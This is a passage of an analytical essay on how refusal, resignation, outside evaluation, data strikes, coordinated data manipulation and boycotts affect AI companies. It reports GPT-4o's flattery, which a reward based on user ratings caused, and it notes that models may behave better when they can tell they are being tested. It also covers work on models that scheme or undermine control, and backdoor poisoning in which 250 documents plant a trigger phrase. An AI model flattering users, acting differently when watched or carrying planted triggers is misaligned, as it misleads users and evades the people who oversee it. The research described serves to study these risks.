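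Artists who refuse to use AI may also be trying to protect their profession. If most illustrators adopt image generators, clients will come to expect the lower prices and faster deadlines the tools allow, and those who draw by hand will have to match them. A respected artist's refusal makes it easier for others to refuse, and it gives festivals and publishers enough human work to fill a programme under a "no AI" rule. This is another case of Glover's spiral, which can also work in reverse, since each artist who gives in makes it harder for the next to refuse.

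Whether refusal can sustain a market for human work depends on buyers. In experiments, people tend to value a picture less when they believe AI made it, which suggests some would pay extra for human work. But many clients only want an adequate picture at a low price. In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, about a quarter of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

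Buyers also need to know whether a work was made by a person. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation that is also campaigning against the Australian proposals, offers a "Human Authored" mark that writers can put on their books. It relies on writers to tell the truth about how they worked. As AI-generated prose becomes harder to recognise, dishonest writers will find it easier to use the mark, which will make it harder for honest writers to charge more for having refused AI.

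## AI safety researchers who join, leave or stay outside the companies

Most of the artists who refused AI wanted payment for their work or control over it. Other critics worry that advanced AI could escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. They broadly agree about the danger, but some of them work at the companies that build the technology, and others think nobody should work there. They disagree mainly about whether joining or refusing gives them more influence.

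### Reasons for joining

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith puts the chance that this kind of technology will destroy humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that in a wiser world none would be allowed to try.

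He joined anyway, partly because the work suited him. He thinks the instructions given to a model are worth getting right, because a model that faithfully obeys badly written ones could still cause a catastrophe. He also wanted to see first-hand how a company makes the decisions he had written about from outside. Leading AI companies can do some things better than outsiders can, such as studying the newest models for dangerous behaviour and sharing credible evidence of it.

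Carlsmith feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that a fair comparison must include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He is also wary of any argument for joining that depends on Anthropic making sacrifices that would cripple its business. This is a large concession, because cautious employees would matter most in those decisions.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises the standard for the whole industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange in which he defended this strategy against Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation. Amodei pointed to expensive choices such as strong safeguards against biological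 weapons and support for a Californian safety law, SB 53. Calvin's objections included $500 billion in deals for computing power and a new policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable.

Both lists could be accurate. Amodei says the strategy works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. That gives the company a reason to adopt safeguards that rivals might copy, but also a reason to avoid any that would make it fall behind.

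### Reasons for refusing

Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of PauseAI, thinks people who join an AI company to influence it are deluding themselves. Elmore (2025) argues in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* that one employee among a thousand cannot redirect a firm with investors and rivals, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". Elmore's main concern is that people who work at the companies, hope to work there or have friends there become less willing to warn the public.

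A reader asked Elmore what would happen if all the safety-minded employees left and less careful people replaced them. Elmore expected that "almost nothing would change at the labs", because these employees were not restraining the companies. On this view, refusing a job helps by leaving more people free to campaign against the technology, not by slowing it down directly.

Another reader, Owen Cotton-Barratt, replied that working at a company can give people a better platform, because they learn more and the public can see this. The attention former employees receive supports his argument, but it also suggests that someone could gain influence by joining and then leaving, which neither camp usually recommends.

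Opponents of joining also say that safety research helps companies build stronger products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about safety, developed a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. OpenAI later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors, has argued that others would soon have done much the same. This replaceability argument is fairly convincing for a method so useful to business, but if it is right, safety researchers can also claim less credit for the invention.

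Even some opponents accept that the companies' research is valuable. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, Joe Rogero credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark work but objects that no major laboratory would notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop until it understood more. The essay *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* opposes even safety jobs at the companies. In a reply, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said that a job there, including one outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers.

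### What insiders can say, and what they stand to lose

Carlsmith negotiated terms before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He promised to treat any serious loss of that freedom as a strong reason to leave. Few new employees are well known enough to get such terms. He also admits that social pressure could still affect what he writes.

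He also suggests that Anthropic should be careful how often it warns of danger, because its warnings carry unusual weight. This may be good tactics, but it is close to what Elmore fears, since a company can always find a reason to delay a warning.

Readers on the forum LessWrong asked why Carlsmith was willing to accept shares in Anthropic, when a finding that Claude was unsafe could cost him a lot of money. In the comments on his essay, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, both to give money away and for his own security and family, and to reconsider later. Another employee thought that owning shares hardly affected their judgement compared with friendships and a high-status job. A reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. An insider's own report is weak evidence here, and nobody has measured the effect.

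A company can also use a respected critic's presence to reassure the public, as SDI's managers hoped to do with university physicists. Carlsmith published his disagreements in an essay partly to prevent this. That probably works for people who read the essay, but many more will know only that a prominent critic took the job.

### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies refused.

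More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, who later called for a boycott. A few DeepMind employees signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

None of the leading developers announced a pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, and in December it said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present the delay as a response to the letter, which he criticized for lacking technical detail.

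In the 1974 moratorium, Berg and his colleagues gave up experiments they could have done themselves, but very few people who signed the 2023 letter could have trained a model larger than GPT-4. They were asking others to abstain, and a company that ignored them lost no staff, data or money. The letter's terms were also harder to apply, because developers had no agreed way to judge in advance whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4, whereas a biologist could tell whether an experiment was on Berg's list. The biologists had also arranged a meeting that would probably end their pause, while the companies had no such meeting to wait for and were competing for a very valuable market.

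The letter had more effect on politics. In April 2023, members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They rejected some of the letter's more alarming claims but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and called for an international summit. In May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Britain held a summit on AI safety in November. The reply is good evidence of the letter's influence because it mentioned the letter by name. The later events are weaker evidence, since ChatGPT's success had already alarmed many governments.

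In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". A commenter on Carlsmith's essay said that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had signed it. Carlsmith supports a ban of the right kind, but he had not signed because he wanted to think through how much public support to require.

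By September 2026, Amodei was himself calling on the industry to slow down, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The letter may have made that position easier to take, but the great improvement in models in the meantime better explains his alarm.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google after ten years. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his remarks would affect the company. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he had not.

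Geoffrey Hinton's departure could hardly have slowed Google down, since he was 75 and the company had thousands of other researchers. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly, so he was not demanding any particular change, and there is no sign that Google made one.

News organisations around the world reported Hinton's warning about AI when he resigned from Google, and he kept repeating it after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. His resignation was more newsworthy than another interview with a Google employee would have been, and it removed an obvious reason to doubt his candour. But a scientist of his standing would have received attention anyway, so his case is a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer could achieve by resigning.

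### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how powerful a threat to leave can be. The board, some of whose directors were known for their concern about AI safety, had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, many of them to join Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because the company could not have replaced nearly all its staff, but the staff used it against directors who had tried to restrain the chief executive from within.

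The departures of 2024 were much smaller. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Leike said his researchers had struggled to get enough. OpenAI soon dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members.

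Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left in April and refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred former employees from ever criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to shares, but Piper then published company documents signed by executives. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI removed the clause and told former employees that it would not enforce it.

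This is one of the clearest cases in which a safety researcher's refusal changed a company's conduct. Kokotajlo objected to one specific rule, outsiders could check whether OpenAI had dropped it, and keeping it would have made hiring harder. Dropping the rule was a small concession, because it made criticism easier but did not give safety researchers more computing power or delay a model. Anthropic later ended its own secret agreements of this kind, and Carlsmith thinks the company was wrong to have used them.

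In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risks, including in public if all else failed. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which gives some protection to employees who report catastrophic risks. The law came more than a year after the letter and had many supporters, so the letter can be only part of the reason it passed.

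Leike left OpenAI but continued the same research at Anthropic, so he exited one company and engaged with another. His move added to the many cautious people already at Anthropic, and Carlsmith accepts that this concentration is a real drawback of joining the company. However, OpenAI continued to do safety research after 2024, including work with the evaluation group Apollo Research on training models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims). The departures fit the prediction that safeguards weaken when cautious people leave, but they do not prove it, especially as Leike left because he thought OpenAI's priorities had already changed.

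### Resignations in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo used his new freedom to help write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which companies automate their own AI research and lose control of the resulting systems. Vice-President JD Vance said the next month that he had read it. Kokotajlo had reached a senior official as a former employee, but there is no good evidence that the scenario changed government policy.

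In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and posted a letter warning that the world was in peril. Future Humanism's *The People Who Built AI Safety Are Walking Away* (2026) describes his resignation as part of a wave of departures in a single week. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI at about the same time and published an essay against its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

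Hitzig's complaint was specific, but OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements, which could become a large new source of income. Sharma described a general unease and made no request that Anthropic could have granted. Later that month the company adopted the policy that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Neither resignation seems to have changed a product. The contrast with the exit agreements suggests that a clear demand isn't enough if meeting it would hurt the company much more than losing one researcher.

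### Evaluators with inside access

Some critics avoid choosing between joining an AI company and staying outside by working for an organisation that inspects AI companies. The best known of these organisations is METR, a California nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

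Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm while the company uses it internally, and some recent incidents began much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it can tell someone is testing it.

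In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove information in agreed categories, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what belongs in them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

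The table compares these terms with earlier ones and with OpenAI's.

| Assessment in 2026 | What the evaluators could use | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Ten working days of testing, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic could review and edit the summary |
| METR on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
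| METR on the speed of AI research, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Four groups at OpenAI, from November | Material within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to carry out embedded assessments, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure behaviour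 such as deception.

These terms are more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible groups when nobody was forcing it to, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise. Altman made that promise in response to Anthropic's, so the episode is some of the best evidence for a race to the top. It also shows that a company can publicly promise to match a rival's safeguard and then adopt a weaker version.

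### What the evaluators found

On 20 October, METR published its review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, the risk that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

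Anthropic could have blocked this review but asked only for small changes that left the conclusions intact. Readers could not have known in advance that it would show this restraint, and a company facing a more damaging review might not. The reviewers had worked only from the internal report, under terms set before the October announcement.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

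Their access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, its private report gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider without access could not have found this. METR agreed in a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

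The public still could not see most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed it and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to give its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. Like the physicists who studied SDI's secret data, it could tell readers whether the hidden evidence mattered, but readers had to trust it.

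Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, many social ties to AI companies, and no powers that Anthropic cannot take away. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority and METR does not. Anthropic published its terms after Gyges wrote, and they answer part of the complaint because they give Anthropic no veto. METR's criticism of Anthropic also suggests that its social ties have not silenced it. But METR still lacks authority, since it can report a danger but cannot order Anthropic to act on it.

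Money could become a bigger problem for other evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on this kind of work. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. An evaluator with a large commercial partnership has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than one that takes no payment.

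So far, inside access has mainly improved what companies disclose. After an earlier review found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. There is no public sign that any of METR's findings led Anthropic to delay a model or slow its research.

### When insiders supply outside campaigns

Several cases support the idea that refusers and insiders need each other. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement, but OpenAI gave way only after the journalist Piper published the details, and Piper needed former employees and their documents to do so. Employees still at the company also objected, which gave managers another reason to act quickly.

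In a larger example, OpenAI announced a plan in December 2024 that would have ended its control by a nonprofit. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to support Musk's lawsuit against the change, and other former employees joined Hinton and various campaigners in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and mentioned its discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The former employees could describe what OpenAI had told its staff about the nonprofit's purpose, but the attorneys general had the legal power to block the plan. The attorneys general might have intervened without the former employees, so the case is better evidence that the two groups worked together than that each was necessary.

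Campaigners can also turn a resignation into a public event, as they did by protesting after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. The protest is good evidence that insiders help outsiders attract attention, but not that the company changed. Outsiders don't always need help from insiders, since the signatories of the 2023 letter got a response from European legislators with very little of it.

METR's November report gave politicians something specific to request. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. The company declined on 4 December. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), accepting that some material should not be published but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His committee could make this request because METR had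 negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence.

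## What happens when users and data are withdrawn: experiments and measurements

Few critics of AI will have the access that METR's staff have at Anthropic. But people who use a chatbot, pay for it or supply its training data already affect it slightly, and they give up that influence if they leave. Researchers can measure some of this influence by training models with and without some people's data, or by comparing sales before and after a boycott.

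### How users shape a model without meaning to

Many chatbots let users rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company trains a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how much people will like an answer. The company then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI found out how much user ratings could affect a model's behaviour when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the users who tried it before its full release liked it. After many people complained that the behaviour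 made the model unusable, OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

Companies also train models on users' conversations. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out, but that AI companies generally do not train on business customers' data. A new corporate customer can therefore replace the money a departing household paid, but usually not its data.

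Managers learn from purchases which products to keep improving. Egan and colleagues put consumer subscriptions at about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 and about 20 per cent of Anthropic's. This weakens the objection that consumer boycotts miss AI companies' main source of revenue, at least for OpenAI.

### When the people who object stop rating

In an invented example, 1,000 users each choose between a flattering answer and a plain answer to the same question. Of these, 300 object to flattery, and 90 per cent of them choose the plain answer. The other 700 mildly enjoy flattery, and 60 per cent of them choose the flattering answer. The flattering answer gets 30 + 420 = 450 votes, and the plain answer wins with 550.

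A standard reward model turns the share of votes for flattery, p, into a difference in score:

r = ln(p / (1 − p))

If everyone votes, r is ln(450/550), or about −0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(r/β), where β (beta) controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot flattered people half the time before training, it will do so 12 per cent of the time afterwards. The table shows what happens if some objectors leave, or if they all stay and vote twice as often.

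| Who votes | Votes for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 450 of 1,000 | 12% |
| All but 200 objectors | 430 of 800 | 82% |
| No objectors | 420 of 700 | 98% |
| Everyone, with objectors voting twice | 480 of 1,300 | 0.5% |

Training starts to favour flattery once more than 125 of the 300 objectors have left, even though nobody in the example changes their mind. This is a selection effect like the one in Hirschman's railway, except that the objectors had an influence without having to complain.

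A company can prevent this result by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are missing, hiring its own raters or writing a rule against flattery. It might also discard the extra votes if it noticed one group voting unusually often. The risk therefore applies to companies that rely on whoever volunteers a rating, and outsiders rarely know how much a particular company relies on volunteers.

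### Whose preferences companies collect

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that such data has often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. They analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from an AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of participants. Some people wanted guardrails or a humanlike manner, and others wanted neither. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, so the sample probably includes few people who refuse to use AI.

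*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticizes existing training methods for often treating such disagreement as noise. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that these methods serve an "average user" who represents no real person well, and wants models to learn each person's preferences within shared safety limits. If companies did this, objectors who left and objectors who stayed would both have less effect on the answers other people get.

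Some direct evidence suggests that a model's behaviour depends on who rates its answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. The experiment compared demographic groups, so it does not show how much a model would change if people who dislike AI stopped rating its answers. Their ratings might differ from other users' by more or less than men's differ from women's.

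People who take part can also change a model deliberately. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two were equally capable, but the public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions. Anthropic later used a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, in training Claude 3. Participants' values clearly reached a product, though Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

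### Data strikes

In a data strike, people act together to withhold data they would otherwise supply to a system. Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen (2019) tested the idea in "Data Strikes", using a public collection of film ratings. They removed the ratings of simulated strikers, retrained a film recommendation system, and measured how well it served the remaining users. They also simulated boycotts, in which a company loses the strikers' business as well as their data. Large strikes made the recommendations noticeably worse, but small ones had little effect.

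Strikers can have more effect by giving their data to a competitor than by only withholding it. In later simulations by Vincent and Hecht (2021), a small competitor sometimes got 80 per cent of the way to the larger company's best performance when only 20 per cent of users gave it their data. This strengthens the competitor, so it helps critics only if the competitor behaves better.

Some strikers can't withdraw data they have already supplied, and a trained model keeps what it learned from that data. *Data Leverage* therefore predicts that a strike's effect will depend on whether regulators can make companies retrain or delete their models. It also suggests that organisers could forecast the effect from learning curves, which show how a system's performance improves as it gets more data.

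These curves suggest that a strike would do little damage to a large language model. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error fell in proportion to D^−0.095, where D is the amount of training text. On that curve, losing a random 30 per cent of the text would raise the error by about 3 per cent, and losing half would raise it by about 7 per cent. A strike would do more damage if it removed nearly all the text on one subject, because other text couldn't replace it.

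A strike can make a system less accurate without making it any more careful or fair. The simulations measure how well a system predicts which films people will like. A strike would still have to persuade managers to change course, and *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes such a strike as "a kind of digital boycott" that can put public pressure on a company.

### Small groups that stay and coordinate

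Users can also keep supplying data but change it together. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their simplest case, a group makes up a fraction α (alpha) of the people whose data a company uses. Every member adds the same unusual signal to their data, along with a label the group has chosen. The group succeeds if the trained system gives that label to anything with the signal. If the signal also appears in a fraction ξ (xi) of other people's data, and the company's system learns the patterns in its data perfectly, the success rate will be at least

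1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

If the signal appears in one in 10,000 ordinary records, a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of users will succeed at least 90 per cent of the time, and one that makes up 1 per cent at least 99 per cent. If the signal appears in one in 100 ordinary records, the formula guarantees the larger group almost no success. Rarity matters so much because the group supplies nearly all the examples of a rare signal.

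The researchers tested the theory on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs, training a language model more than 2,000 times to identify people's skills. Groups making up less than 1 per cent of the freelancers could control how the model labelled CVs that contained their signal. In a 2024 study by Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, fans who controlled less than 0.01 per cent of a music service's training data could greatly increase recommendations of a little-known song by choosing where to put it in their playlists.

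Large language models can be just as sensitive. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. Roughly the same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though the larger one had trained on far more text. But the documents did not change the model's general behaviour or its values. The experiment simulated sabotage, which companies try to filter out and which could harm other users.

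Coordination is harder than these results suggest. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), a group of 0.25 per cent with 10 per cent noisy data did better than a group twice as large with 40 per cent noisy data. Organisers may therefore gain more from clear instructions than from extra members. Other campaigns can also interfere. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success could drop from nearly 100 per cent when it acted alone to nearly 25 per cent when a second group also acted. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) offers a way for each group to estimate its prospects without knowing everything about the others.

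*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. The method protects users' privacy, but a company that adopts it can unintentionally make it harder for users to steer the model together.

Coordinated participation needs far fewer people than a data strike. Removing a few thousand examples from a training set of billions hardly changes the model, whereas a group that plants a signal in the data may supply the only examples of it. But this usually gives the group control over just one narrow behaviour. People who want a company to abandon a military contract, for example, would not advance that goal by changing how its model labels CVs.

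### Websites that block AI crawlers

AI companies collect text with crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy their pages. A site can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, and many sites now do. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that within a year, sites had fully restricted about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most actively maintained sources.

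Crawlers can ignore a request in robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for access, found that about 13 per cent of AI bots' requests ignored these files in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 per cent six months earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but its data come from the sites it serves.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested what developers would lose by respecting opt-out requests. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters with and without text from the sites that had opted out. Excluding this text barely changed the models' general knowledge, but excluding major publishers made them worse on biomedical subjects. This fits the prediction that refusers have more influence when they are hard to replace, so a medical publisher may have bargaining power that most bloggers lack.

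Sites that block AI crawlers may also lose traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025) estimated that large news publishers that blocked them had 23 per cent less total traffic, and 14 per cent fewer human visitors, than they would have had otherwise.

Google's AI Overviews answer a search query above the ordinary results and cite websites as sources. Until 2026, a site could leave the overviews only by giving up some of its place in ordinary search. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) tracked sites that blocked AI crawlers after Google removed this penalty. Eleven weeks later, the overviews cited the typical blocking site as often as before, and the share of these sites that went uncited had not risen.

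The search penalty therefore did not explain why sites had stayed, and the study could not determine what did. Some sites may have wanted the clicks, Google was paying others, and some may have been waiting for their competitors to move first. Google's setting also covers a whole site or section, so it may not have suited publishers who wanted to withhold only some pages. A site that leaves on its own achieves little because the overview will cite another source. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* points out that publishers who are hard to replace, or who act together, may now be able to negotiate payment without leaving. This is Hirschman's point that a credible threat to leave can strengthen voice.

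### Images altered to hinder training

Artists can protect their images with software that makes changes people can barely see but that mislead a model trained on them. Glaze, which a team at the University of Chicago released in 2023, is designed to stop a model from copying an artist's style. In the team's tests, it disrupted more than 92 per cent of imitation attempts under normal conditions and more than 85 per cent when the imitator tried to get around it.

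The same team's Nightshade goes further and is designed to damage the model. Fewer than 100 altered images could make one leading image generator respond wrongly to a particular request, for example by drawing the wrong animal. The team wanted to make unlicensed training risky enough that developers would prefer to pay for images.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that simple, widely available image processing could defeat Glaze and similar tools. In 2025 another team built LightShed, which could detect with 99.98 per cent accuracy whether Nightshade had altered an image, and could remove most of the protection. An artist can't update an image that someone has already downloaded, so its protection has to withstand every removal method that developers invent later.

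These tools may still make copying slower and more expensive, and a developer in a hurry may skip protected images. But there is no public evidence that they have made any major developer pay for licences or change its training policy, and artists have got more from contracts and lawsuits.

### What boycotts and divestment have done elsewhere

Economists have much better sales data for groceries than for chatbots. The best studies compare a boycotted product with similar ones, since sales also change with the season and the price. Accounting for these changes can greatly alter the result. After France opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, many Americans called for a boycott of French wine. Chavis and Leslie (2009) estimated that sales were 26 per cent lower at the worst point and 13 per cent lower over six months. Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007) attributed the apparent fall to seasonal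 patterns and a longer decline, and found no effect from the boycott.

A loud campaign can also backfire. In 2020 the head of Goya, an American food company, praised President Trump, and critics called for a boycott. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent as Trump's supporters bought more, then returned to normal within three weeks. The same researchers found that a boycott of Bud Light had a large and lasting effect. Conservatives stopped buying the beer in April 2023 after a promotion with a transgender influencer, and sales were about 28 per cent lower over the next three months. Drinkers could easily switch to a similar beer, and other people could see which beer they were drinking.

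Consumers have also won a specific demand. In 2011 Israelis used Facebook to organise a boycott of cottage cheese because its price had risen steeply. Hendel, Lach and Spiegel (2017) estimated that without the boycott, demand would have been 30 per cent higher at the start. Companies cut their prices at once, and prices were still low six years later. The boycotters had asked for a price cut, which the companies could make immediately and any shopper could check.

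Divestment has usually had smaller direct effects. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that the campaign to sell shares in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on the companies' value. Berk and van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that recent socially responsible investing changed targeted companies' cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Other investors bought the shares, as the "Exit versus Voice" model predicts.

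If divestment did work, it might make some companies behave worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2022) found that heavily polluting firms polluted more when raising money became more expensive, perhaps because they could not afford cleaner equipment. An AI company short of money might similarly cut spending on safety research before spending on its main product, though nobody has tested this.

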